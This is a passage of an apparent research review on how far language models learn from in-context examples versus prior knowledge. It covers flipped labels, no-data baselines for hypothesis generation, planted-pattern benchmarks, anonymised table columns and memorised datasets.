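Training on unfamiliar labels might help if familiar label words are part of the problem. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and unrelated words. A model can get such a task right only by learning from the demonstrations how inputs are paired with symbols. They then tested the models on eleven new tasks, with four demonstrations per class.

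| Flan-PaLM size | Instructions and real labels | Instructions, arbitrary labels | No instructions, arbitrary labels | Gain with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% | 26.5 points |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 33.7 points |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% | 34.0 points |

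Symbol tuning's gains on flipped labels are impressive because its training included no flipped labels. But the models started far below chance at following the flipped labels and, on average, ended at about chance. Symbol tuning undid the damage from instruction tuning, leaving the models to follow the demonstrations about as often as their prior knowledge. The smallest model also got worse at ordinary tasks, perhaps because it had lost some useful knowledge.

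Symbol tuning also helped on tasks with no label words, which are more relevant to finding patterns. One set gives the model four pairs of number lists, and the model has to work out the rule connecting the two lists in each pair, such as removing the last element. The gains ranged from 3.6 points for the largest model to 18.2 for the smallest.

Training on the flipped task itself also helps. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a task where a model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models that only saw demonstrations did very poorly, while models trained on the swapped answers did much better.

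### An override rate that can only be zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets covering sentiment, inference between sentences, paraphrase, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt contained one to eight demonstrations. Every model had a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero on every task, which led Krishna Kumar to conclude that models of this size can't flip their labels.

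The paper defines the rate, for prompts with flipped labels, as

$$P\big[\,f(x) = y^*(x)\ \text{ and }\ f(x) = \phi(y^*(x))\,\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y^*(x)$ the true label and $\phi$ the rule that changes the labels. In the two-way tasks, $\phi$ swaps the two labels. In the others, it moves each label on to the next. It never leaves a label where it was, so an answer could satisfy both conditions only by being two different labels at once. A model that flipped perfectly would score zero, and so would one that ignored the demonstrations. The zeros are therefore a product of the definition and carry no information about the models. The paper's introduction describes the rate differently, as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped labels. That quantity is a sensible measure, and the paper reports it separately under the name "prompt alignment". It is well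 above zero.

The remaining figures are accuracies on a set of film-review sentences. In a two-way task, every answer that isn't the true label is the flipped one, so accuracy alone gives the share of answers that followed the flip.

| Model | 8 correct labels | 1 flipped label | 8 flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
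| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% |

After eight flipped demonstrations, the base Llama model followed the flip on 62.6% of the sentences. No model came close to a full flip, but all of them followed the flip more often as demonstrations were added, and for most the rate was still rising at eight. Eight in total is also far fewer than the 16 per class that Lu and colleagues used. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped more than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-way tasks, which supports the earlier finding about instruction tuning.

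Another difficulty is that each prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, followed by examples with wrong labels. A model that gives the true sentiment is following the instruction, and may be treating the labels as mistakes. That would be reasonable, so the 43-million-to-one calculation above doesn't establish which answer is right here.

Krishna Kumar's conclusion has better support on tasks with more than two labels. In a news-topic task, the demonstrations moved each label one place along a list of four, which disrupted the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's old pairing of topics and labels without teaching it the new one. The model gave the true topic 43.9% of the time, the demonstrated topic 20.8% of the time, and neither about 35% of the time.

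### Tests on newer models and longer prompts

A percentage near 50 can hide a close contest between two strong influences or a weak effect of both. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measure the two separately. They gave each model 12 demonstrations twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with those labels exchanged. For each version they computed a margin $m$, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. If $R$ is the pull of the demonstrations and $P$ the pull of the words' usual meaning, then

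$$m_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

so half the sum of the two margins gives $R$ and half the difference gives $P$. The results for four base models from the Qwen3 family are as follows.

| Qwen3 size | Pull of the demonstrations, $R$ | Pull of the usual meaning, $P$ | Flipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
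| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Larger models have stronger priors, but the pull of the demonstrations grows faster. At 8 billion parameters, the flipped margin favours the demonstrated label by almost 3 to 1. Lu and colleagues found the same trend, but here it appears in models they would have counted as small. Instruction tuning made less difference than it did in Flan-PaLM. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it multiplied the pull of both the prior and the demonstrations by about 2.5, and the ratio of $P$ to $R$ rose only from 0.88 to 0.92.

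Other recent results also contradict the idea of a fixed size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model flipped its answers on narrowly defined tasks when it reasoned step by step.

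The number of demonstrations matters at least as much as model size. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* found that wrong worked examples made little difference when there were four or five of them, but cut accuracy by about half on some tasks when there were 40. Min and colleagues' conclusions about what models learn from demonstrations may therefore hold only for short prompts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about itself, after demonstrations that answered as a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then rapidly, and levelled off before 128 demonstrations. If responses to flipped labels follow a similar curve, researchers who test only short contexts could mistake the slow start for a permanent limit of the kind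 Kossen and colleagues proposed.

The pattern extends to models that process images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), some models assigned almost no probability to the correct count in altered images when it contradicted their prior knowledge. With 16 demonstrations, that probability rose substantially, while the probability of the correct count in unaltered images stayed about the same.

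*A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) includes the most current models in these tests. The models predict properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, from a table of labelled examples. The scores below are for predicting whether a peptide will assemble into larger structures, with 294 examples in the prompt. They are macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and count each class equally.

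| Model | Correct labels | No examples | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.857 | 0.696 | 0.164 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.816 | 0.688 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.826 | 0.685 | 0.184 |

Following the flipped labels completely would have lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score to roughly 0.12, so the model followed them almost completely. On each of the paper's other four tasks, all three models also did worse with flipped labels than with no examples.

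This result is very different from those of the 2022 models, but the conditions made it easier to follow the examples. The prompt told the models to prefer patterns supported by the examples, and there were hundreds of examples. The prior was also fairly weak. On a different task, predicting whether a peptide is active at a liquid's surface, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.291 without examples, less than it would have scored by always choosing the more common answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore show that a current model will follow data that contradicts its prior when it is told to and its prior is weak. Familiar labels such as "positive" and "negative" would be a harder test.

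Models can also follow demonstrations too closely. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that when the example labels were nonsense words, models of up to about 8 billion parameters put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on a sensible answer such as "dog". A user who wants answers based on the data therefore needs a model that follows labels reliably but can also detect when they are uninformative.

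### Following a flip and finding a pattern

A flipped-label experiment shows whether a single prediction follows the model's prior knowledge or the example labels. It takes little effort to run, and the expected result in each case is known exactly. But the model has to learn very little to follow the flipped labels. In sentiment classification, it can already tell a good review from a bad one, so the examples only have to show that the labels are swapped. The model still relies on prior knowledge for the harder part of the task, recognising sentiment.

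Some of the other tasks come closer to testing whether models can discover a pattern. In the private-message task, models had to pick up two people's writing habits. Lu and colleagues also gave models lists of 16 numbers labelled "foo" or "bar" according to a hidden linear rule, so prior knowledge about words couldn't help. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points.

Even so, the models in these experiments output labels, not descriptions of the pattern. A model could sort messages by author without being able to say how the two styles differ, or it could name a plausible difference that it didn't use to sort them. Someone who asks what a dataset shows wants a description, and a model that follows flipped labels one at a time might still describe the familiar pattern when asked for a summary. Liu, Yu and He tested this more directly by flipping labels and asking for written hypotheses.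 Their experiment belongs with those that withhold the data altogether.

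## Experiments that take the data away before asking for hypotheses

A direct way to measure how much a dataset contributes to an answer is to ask the question without it and score the reply as usual. This score is the no-data baseline. If a model's hypotheses about fake hotel reviews are as accurate without any reviews as with 30, the reviews added nothing to the score. It is harder to establish whether the model ignored them.

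### Five tasks with and without examples

Liu, Yu and He made this comparison on five tasks. In four, the model had to say what distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fictitious ones, unhealthy online comments from healthy ones, funny Reddit jokes from unfunny ones, and chest X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't. In the fifth, it had to say which questions about an image lead a model to report an object that isn't there. They used GPT-4o for most runs and repeated the simplest version with Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

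The model wrote five hypotheses per task, using one of three methods. In the single-prompt method, it read a task description and 30 labelled examples and answered once. Iterative refinement added three rounds of feedback, in which a program ranked the hypotheses by their accuracy on separate validation data and the model tried to improve on the top five. The third method, HypoGeniC, had 50 examples. It keeps a score for each hypothesis, collects examples that the current hypotheses get wrong, and has the model write new hypotheses from those examples. The software's PyPI page, *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, describes HypoGeniC as generating hypotheses solely from the given datasets.

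In the runs without examples, the prompt contained only the task description. A model then used each hypothesis to sort unseen test examples. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o sorted correctly, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Best of five hypotheses, without examples | Best of five, with examples | Average of five, without examples | Average of five, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
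| Single prompt | 68.62 | 68.56 | 62.12 | 62.72 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.76 | 66.68 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 63.76 | 63.04 |

The runs without examples scored higher in five of the six comparisons, though never by more than 1.5 points. Results for the other two models were similar: Qwen2-VL's best hypotheses averaged 64.98% without examples and 63.80% with them, and Gemini's averaged 64.40% without and 64.08% with. Giving GPT-4o more examples, up to 100 on two of the tasks, didn't help either.

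Raters noticed little difference between hypotheses written with and without examples. Language models rated those written without examples slightly higher for helpfulness (4.01 out of 5 against 3.95) and novelty (2.67 against 2.45). Nine people compared pairs of hypotheses on the three text tasks. They preferred the one written without examples in 38 to 43% of cases and the one written with them in 34 to 37%, and couldn't decide about the rest. Such ratings partly depend on whether a hypothesis sounds right, and general knowledge is a good source of hypotheses that do. Sometimes the two conditions produced almost the same sentence. For example, GPT-4o proposed that truthful hotel reviews mention both good and bad aspects of a stay, whether or not it had seen examples.

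The accuracy scores reflect the hypotheses, not only what the scoring model already knew. When GPT-4o judged whether hotel reviews were truthful without a hypothesis, it was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. The best hypothesis raised its accuracy to 69.0%. A deliberately misleading hypothesis, that truthful reviews contain only positive words, lowered it to 41.6%.

### Why equal scores are weak evidence

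Liu, Yu and He conclude that the model relies mainly on its prior when it writes hypotheses. The equal scores don't establish this, because a hypothesis based on a correct prior can score as well against the true labels as one based on a correct reading of the examples. The same was true of the original table of sleep and test results.

Liu, Yu and He also tried flipping the labels, which separates the two explanations. When the prompt listed the examples under two headings, swapping the groups lowered the best hypothesis's score from 68.56% to 65.15% and the average score from 62.72% to 59.96%. When each example came with its own label, the flip lowered the best score by only 0.4 points and the average by 0.9. If the model had fully accepted the flipped labels, it would have described the wrong class every time, and its average would have fallen to about 37%. The larger drop in the average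 would be expected if roughly one hypothesis in nine had reversed, so on these tasks the prior did decide the direction of most hypotheses.

Hotel reviews were the exception. With flipped labels, the best hypothesis scored about 4.5 points below the one written without examples. When the model applied several hypotheses together, the flip changed nearly half of its predictions. Accuracy can stay similar despite such changes, because in a task with two possible answers, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. GPT-4o's hypotheses about hotel reviews therefore depended on the reviews it had read. Without a hypothesis, it also did worse on this task than on the others, so its prior may have been weaker here.

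A smaller test suggests how a model can read its examples and still keep its prior. Liu, Yu and He gave GPT-4o six supposedly positive texts and asked it to describe what they had in common and list the ones that supported its description. They had replaced up to five of the six with negative texts. With five replaced, GPT-4o cited about one positive example on average, the only one left, and consistently avoided citing the negative ones. It had evidently read the texts closely enough to tell them apart, but it used them to illustrate a description it could have written before seeing them.

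As in Krishna Kumar's experiment, the model may reasonably have treated the contradictory examples as mislabelled, since the prompt asked for a pattern of positive sentiment. The same may be true of the other tasks, whose prompts asked what makes a review truthful or a joke funny.

The three models also date from 2024. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted flipped labels almost completely in the peptide experiment, which suggests that current models might behave differently, but that experiment asked for labels rather than written hypotheses.

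### Patterns that an experimenter has planted

A model can't score well from prior knowledge alone if the experimenter invents the pattern, generates data that follow it and checks whether the model finds it. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built five tasks of this kind and measured how much of the invented pattern each of four models recovered, mostly using HypoGeniC. In the easiest version, with one relevant feature and no noise, the best model, a DeepSeek reasoning model, recovered 93.8%. Its recovery fell to 40.0% when the outcomes were noisy and to 38.3% when the data contained irrelevant features. Rules that combined two features were no harder than simple ones, and two of the models did better on them, but the best result on more complex combinations was 38.8%. All four models did worse when the texts only hinted at the relevant features.

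A model might guess a planted pattern without seeing the data. The researchers therefore also asked for hypotheses without providing any data, and the results varied greatly between tasks. The figures below are for the easiest versions of the tasks.

| Task | Recovery without data | Recovery with data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | below 20% for every model | 66.7% for the best model |
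| Personality prediction | below 20% for every model | 48.3% for the best model |
| College admission | above 50% for every model | 100% for two models |
| Shoe sales | above 50% for every model | 100% for three models |

The admission rules follow common sense, such as admitting students with an A in maths, so a model could score above 50% on that task without any information from the dataset. On the election and personality tasks, the best models' recovery more than doubled when they were given the data. These models were able to learn a pattern from examples when prior knowledge didn't supply it.

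The researchers then inverted the admission rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. They kept the features and difficulty levels the same, so only the fit with prior knowledge changed. With few features and simple rules, every model except GPT still found the inverted pattern. As the rules became more complicated, average recovery fell below 15%, and with many irrelevant features Qwen's fell to zero. Complexity also makes ordinary rules harder to recover, so the prior can't account for the whole decline. But the result fits the idea that models fall back on their priors when they can extract little from the data.

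*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a newer benchmark that is closer to real data analysis. It has 351 patterns planted in 15 simulated tables of 1 to 10 million rows. The model gets a table and the name of an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, but no hint of which of the 53 to 65 columns matter. A correct answer has to specify the variables, the form of the relationship, any group it is limited to, and the size of the effect to within 10%. The evaluator checks each claim by changing the variables in the simulation and measuring the effect on the outcome.

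All the language-model methods ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. HypAgent, an agent built for the task, recovered 51% of the planted patterns, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, recovered 39%. A version that couldn't run code and saw only 1,000 rows and a summary of each column still recovered 33%.

That last figure is surprisingly close to what Claude Code achieved with the whole table, although it isn't a no-data baseline. Guessing may partly explain this. Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, proposed the planted patterns from the subject area, the column names and types, and the outcome, and one Claude model may well propose the same patterns as another. The stronger methods recovered 58 to 84% of the patterns that depended on a combination of columns, such as a ratio, which people or models might think of without data. These methods did much worse on thresholds and on trends that reverse when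 groups are pooled.

Guessing can't explain all the results, since a guess would rarely be within 10% of the size of an effect. HypAgent's combined score for accuracy and coverage also rose with more data, from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with 10 million, while most other methods' scores stayed flat or fell. For 119 of the 172 patterns it missed, HypAgent identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

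### Questions that give away the answer

Planted patterns are artificial, but with benchmarks based on published research, the model may remember the finding or the question may reveal it. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) contains 264 tasks drawn from more than 20 papers. One task is to find how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men, so the model is given the variables and the groups and only has to find the relationship. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the answer matches the published finding in its scope, its variables and the relationship between them.

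To detect memorised findings, the developers included a baseline that sees the question and a description of the dataset but not the data.

| Model | Score without the data | Score when writing code to analyse the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.5 | 12.1 |

GPT-4o scored zero because it refused to guess, so its score doesn't show how much it knew. Llama 3 guessed, and scored almost as well as when it analysed the data. But revised results for the same benchmark in 2025 put Llama 3's score with code at 18.9, which means the data did help, though it could get about 60% of that score without them.

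Averages like these can also hide differences between questions, because some questions give more information about the answer than others. The agents tested on *DiscoveryBench* did better when the question supplied the variables and the groups than when they had to find one of these themselves. If a model without the data scored 60 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, its average of 30 would describe neither half. A no-data baseline is therefore more informative when researchers report it for each question.

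### Thinking of a hypothesis and choosing one

Labelled data can help a model think of hypotheses, and can help a model or a person choose between them. Liu, Yu and He removed the data only from the step of thinking of hypotheses. In the refinement runs "without examples", the model still received each hypothesis's accuracy on 100 to 400 labelled validation examples. Even with a single prompt, picking the best of five hypotheses requires some labels.

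In their results, choosing among hypotheses helped far more than adding examples to the prompt. Adding 30 examples to the single prompt improved the average hypothesis by 0.6 points, while taking the best of five, with no examples in the prompt, gained 6.5 points over the average. For hotel reviews, the two gains were 2.7 and 12.1 points. Some of the gain from choosing is luck, since the top score out of five on a limited test set will usually be a little too high. But refinement also raised the average from 62.1% to 66.8% without showing the model any examples. Liu, Yu and He likewise conclude that the data helped select hypotheses but not generate them.

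This may also explain an apparent contradiction with *HypoBench*, which includes seven real-world tasks as well as the planted ones. There, hypotheses produced from examples were more accurate than those produced from the task description alone. HypoGeniC uses labelled data both to write its hypotheses and to rank them, so part of its advantage may come from the ranking. When Liu, Yu and He gave feedback from labelled data to both sides of their comparison, the advantage disappeared.

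*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) studies hypothesis selection on benchmarks of neural-network designs and settings, where real measurements show which hypotheses are true. Models proposed ten hypotheses at a time, either from a description of the benchmark or after seeing 100 measurements. The researchers also measured the models' prior explicitly by asking them how likely various claims were to be true. The selected hypotheses were true more often than the models had expected.

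Examples help a model generate a hypothesis more when the model's prior knowledge doesn't include a good one, as in the election and personality tasks, where models without data recovered under 20% of the planted pattern. Examples also help more with details that general knowledge can't provide, such as the point at which an effect begins. Removing the stage in which HypAgent examines the full dataset to work out a promising idea cut its recovery from 51% to 15%.

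For a familiar subject, it can therefore be reasonable to have a model propose hypotheses from memory and then test them on unseen data. But as in the number game, no amount of data can reveal a pattern that isn't among the candidates, so a model that proposes hypotheses only from prior knowledge will miss surprising patterns.

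## Experiments that remove names from tables and number series

Some experiments keep every value in a dataset but remove the words that describe the values, so that a column called "education" becomes "x1". A linear regression gives the same coefficients either way, because it doesn't use column names. If a language model's accuracy falls sharply, the model must have been relying partly on the names.

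A column name like "education" may affect a model's predictions by bringing in general knowledge, such as the fact that graduates tend to earn more, or by helping the model recall the exact table from its training data. Some models' predictions also change whenever a prompt is reworded, even if the original wording was meaningless.

### One row in two forms

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to separately measure how well a model interprets raw numbers and how well it uses prior knowledge of a subject. They rewrote their prompts in four ways, two that removed meaning and two that added it.

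| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerise | Turns each row into numbers between 0 and 1 | "education=PhD, age=33" becomes "1.0, 0.33" |
| Decontextualise | Takes the subject out of the task description | "Predict the path of a ball" becomes "predict y from x" |
| Verbalise | Names each feature and writes codes as words | "1, married, 27" becomes "gender=female, marital status=married, age=27" |
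| Contextualise | Adds the subject and tells the model to use its knowledge of it | "Predict y from x" becomes "predict whether this person has a high income" |

The same person appears as "features: [1.0, 0.33], class 0" in one prompt and as "education=PhD, age=33, high income" in the other. The scaling matters because a model shown enough ages in years might recognise them from their range.

Siddiqui and colleagues gave GPT-4 only numbers, 25 points from each of ten simple curves. It could model straight lines and parabolas but struggled with periodic curves, and overall it did much worse than a small neural network.

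They then gave GPT-4 100 rows from a census table with 13 features per person and asked it to predict other people's income class. To make the original table harder to recall, they had renamed columns, merged some and added noise to the ages. GPT-4 was right 62.6% of the time with numbers and 79.4% with words. A neural network reached 73.9% with 100 examples and 82.0% with 10,000.

GPT-4's explanations also changed. Given words, it wrote that people with higher degrees, married people and managers tend to earn more. Given numbers, it relied on the survey weight, which records how many people a row represents and has little to do with income. One of its rules required two features to be above 1, which no row could satisfy if the scaling worked as described.

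Siddiqui and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the five most informative features. The five it chose from the numbers again included the survey weight, and a neural network using only those features reached 76.2%. With the five it chose from the words, the network reached 82.6%, close to the 83.0% from a statistical method that had 10,000 rows. They take this as a sign that GPT-4 combines data and knowledge efficiently. However, a model could list degree, marital status, occupation, working hours and capital gains without seeing any rows, and they don't report a baseline without data for this task.

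A test on atmospheric carbon dioxide comes closer to the task of describing a pattern. GPT-4 received measurements up to 1980 and had to predict levels for 1990 to 1992. Given only the numbers, it identified a rising trend with regular waves, but its predictions were too low and their waves had the wrong frequency. When the prompt also included words, it predicted about as well as a statistical model designed by an expert. Its description of the pattern now mentioned fossil fuels, plant growth and an accelerating rise, though Siddiqui and colleagues say the acceleration was not directly apparent in the data. The description is accurate, but a reader could not tell which parts came from the measurements.

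### Newer models, with and without names

GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison also changed more than the words, since the prompts with words contained unscaled values and an instruction to use background knowledge. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison that kept the values the same. It covers five models from different developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 20 scientific tables, six of which were released after the models' training data ended.

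The score is $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Adding the names raised the median score by 0.343 with five examples in the prompt, but by only 0.04 with 100 examples. Adding an instruction to treat the names as informative raised the score by just 0.014 with five examples, so the similar instruction in Siddiqui and colleagues' prompts may not have mattered much.

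Ma and colleagues also tried names that didn't fit the data. These are the results with five examples.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median $R^2$ over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, with the values on a different scale | 0.234 |
| Names from the right subject, on the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated subject | −0.063 |

These models did about as well with names on the wrong columns as with no names. If they had relied on the names and ignored the numbers, they would have done badly, so they must have either detected the mismatch or given the names little weight.

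In 25 further tasks, the data could not determine the answer. One task was about how far a beam bends, which depends on its width but much more strongly on its depth. The width and depth were equal in every example, so the models could not tell from the numbers which mattered more. They then had to predict the bending of beams whose width and depth differed. They generally relied on the names, and swapping the two names reversed the typical prediction. With neutral descriptions, they showed no preference. Relying on the names was a proper use of a prior here, because the examples gave no evidence either way.

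Next, Ma and colleagues replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. They scored predictions from +1 (the roles implied by the names) to −1 (the reverse). When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24, compared with −0.86 when the same examples came with neutral descriptions. In prompts with 20 examples, the influence of the names fell towards zero as contradictory examples replaced the others. For four of the five models, a Bayesian formula fitted to prompts with up to five contradictory examples also predicted the results for prompts with 8 to 20.

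This partly supports the idea that models have a strong prior and weigh it fairly. The examples came from exact formulas, so one contradicting example is enough in principle to show which input plays which role. Models that needed many such examples were learning little from each row, which lets a prior last longer than it should. They also made their predictions without running code.

The models differed greatly in how much they relied on prior knowledge. Ma and colleagues estimate the share of a prediction that comes from the prior rather than the examples at 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest using a model with a low share when the data may depart from established knowledge, but such a model does worse when the data don't settle the answer. On the tasks where only the names could help, DeepSeek's error was 46% and Gemini's was 17%. Reliance on the prior also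 varied by subject. In a task on the shear strength of soil, predictions matched what the names suggested even when all five examples contradicted it.

### Tables that models know by heart

Names can also help a model recall the answers themselves. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) developed four tests for such recall in *Elephants Never Forget*. The tests use the fact that most public tables exist as text files that could have been in the training data.

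| Test | What the model sees | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The first rows of the file | The next rows, word for word |
| Row completion | Several rows from a random place | The next row |
| Feature completion | One row without a highly distinctive value, such as a name | The missing value |
| First token | Several rows from a random place | The first token of the next row |

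A model can't consistently guess a stranger's name or a measurement with many decimal places, so passing a test that asks for them is strong evidence of memorisation. Failing is weaker evidence against it, because the model may have memorised the table even if the prompt didn't elicit it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six older public tables. GPT-4 could reproduce two classic teaching datasets in full, one of iris flowers and one of wines. Neither model passed any of the tests on five tables that had not been freely available online before 2022.

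Bordt and colleagues then measured how accurately the models predicted outcomes from 20 examples, presenting each table in four formats. The averages below are for GPT-4 on five memorised tables and four newer ones. They exclude a table about a fictional spaceship, whose invented column names gave the model little real-world knowledge to use.

| Format | Memorised tables | Newer tables |
|---|---|---|
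| Original file | 89% | 69% |
| A few unimportant digits changed and identifiers altered | 85% | 70% |
| Columns reworded, values rounded, dataset's name withheld | 83% | 70% |
| Columns called X1, X2 and so on, values standardised | 74% | 55% |

The first three formats keep the meaning of the columns, so a model that works from meaning should do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 did so on the newer tables, but it lost about 6 points on the memorised ones, which is how much recall had contributed. The drop was largest on the Titanic passenger table. GPT-4 correctly predicted who survived 96% of the time from the original file, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic regression. After the small edits to digits and identifiers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 82%.

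The last format removes the values' meaning and natural scale. GPT-4 lost 15 points on the newer tables in this format, although it had never memorised them. Most of its performance on those tables seems to have come from general knowledge about things like age, work and income.

Bordt and colleagues also checked how well the models learned from numbers alone, using artificial data with a straight boundary between two classes. With two columns and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly matched logistic regression. As the number of columns grew, their performance dropped faster than that of the standard methods.

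Both findings have held up on a much newer model. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables with every example of one class removed, then asked it to label rows of that class. A method that learns only from the prompt scores zero, because it has no examples of the missing label. Claude labelled the iris and breast cancer rows almost perfectly and did well on two other tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki attribute this to memorisation. In a table with only two classes, though, a model might also infer that there is a second class because the new rows look unusual.

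They then converted 31 tables into versions with different numbers of columns, mixing the original columns at random so that most of the information survived but no column had a meaning of its own. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With about 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always choosing the most common class. Claude could still find and copy the answer when it was in one of 60 columns, so poor reading of the file doesn't explain the drop. Rounding the numbers made no difference. Claude had to answer in one pass without tools, so these results don't apply to an agent that can fit a regression in code.

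### What a drop does not show

Removing names takes away useful information, so an economist would also make worse predictions from the census table if its columns were labelled x1 to x13. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a model was using the names, but not that using them was a mistake.

*LLM-ACES* (2026) asks models to work out the equations behind measurements of changing systems. It reports that Qwen3-32B did markedly worse when generic labels replaced the variable names, and treats the drop as a sign that the model had memorised the equations. But a name such as "predator population" would also help a model that knew some ecology and had never seen the benchmark. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) is more careful, acknowledging that hiding names can't by itself rule out memorisation. It also includes recent artificial tables whose rows could not have been in the training data.

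The comparison also needs a suitable baseline. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) re-examines published results for a table of credit applicants. A model scored 0.09 lower with altered column names than with the original ones, but 0.13 higher with no names, so the drop does not establish that the original names were useful. The version without names was also an imperfect baseline, because it lacked the sentences around the values. *Beyond Correctness* therefore recommends replacing each name with a code like "feature_001" and leaving everything else unchanged.

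That still leaves the possibility that any change of wording affects the result. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested this with artificial data in which an outcome is a weighted sum of ten random inputs plus a little noise:

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i X_i + \varepsilon$$

Neither the inputs nor their names had any real-world meaning. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius renamed the inputs (for example, from "X0" to "First_Variable"), reversed the order of the examples, shuffled the columns, shortened the decimals or switched to a different text format. None of these changes should affect a prediction. The table shows how much GPT-4o-mini's average error changed on one version of the data, whose inputs followed a bell curve.

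| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | After training on 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26% | 28% | 29% | 2% |
| Order of variables | 3% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Number of decimals | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Text format | 6% | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Order of examples | 34% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

With inputs from a more lopsided distribution and ten examples, renaming the variables changed the error by 82%. An increase of that size takes the error from 0.87 to 1.59, the same as always predicting the average, so a meaningless change of names erased everything the model had learned from the examples.

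The model had learned little from the examples. On the bell-curve data, its error was 0.92 with ten examples and 0.93 with 500, while a linear regression using all 4,000 training rows had an error of 0.08. Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order helped with 10 or 20 examples but made the results slightly worse with 500.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model by 2024 standards, and the effect varies between models. Renaming the variables changed the error of Llama 3 8B by less than 3%. That model's attention was stronger on examples and columns at the beginning and end of the prompt than on those in the middle, which may explain part of its sensitivity to order. When Ma and colleagues repeated their 2026 test in a different prompt format, they found a similar benefit from names (0.305), so the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain their result. Other researchers who replace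 names with codes would need to compare at least two sets of codes to be equally sure.

### Number series with nothing to find

A bare series of numbers has no names, so a model can't use knowledge of a subject to find the answer. But it can still answer as though there must be a rule. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 724 series of whole numbers. The title uses Francis Bacon's term for errors common to all people, such as seeing more order in the world than there is.

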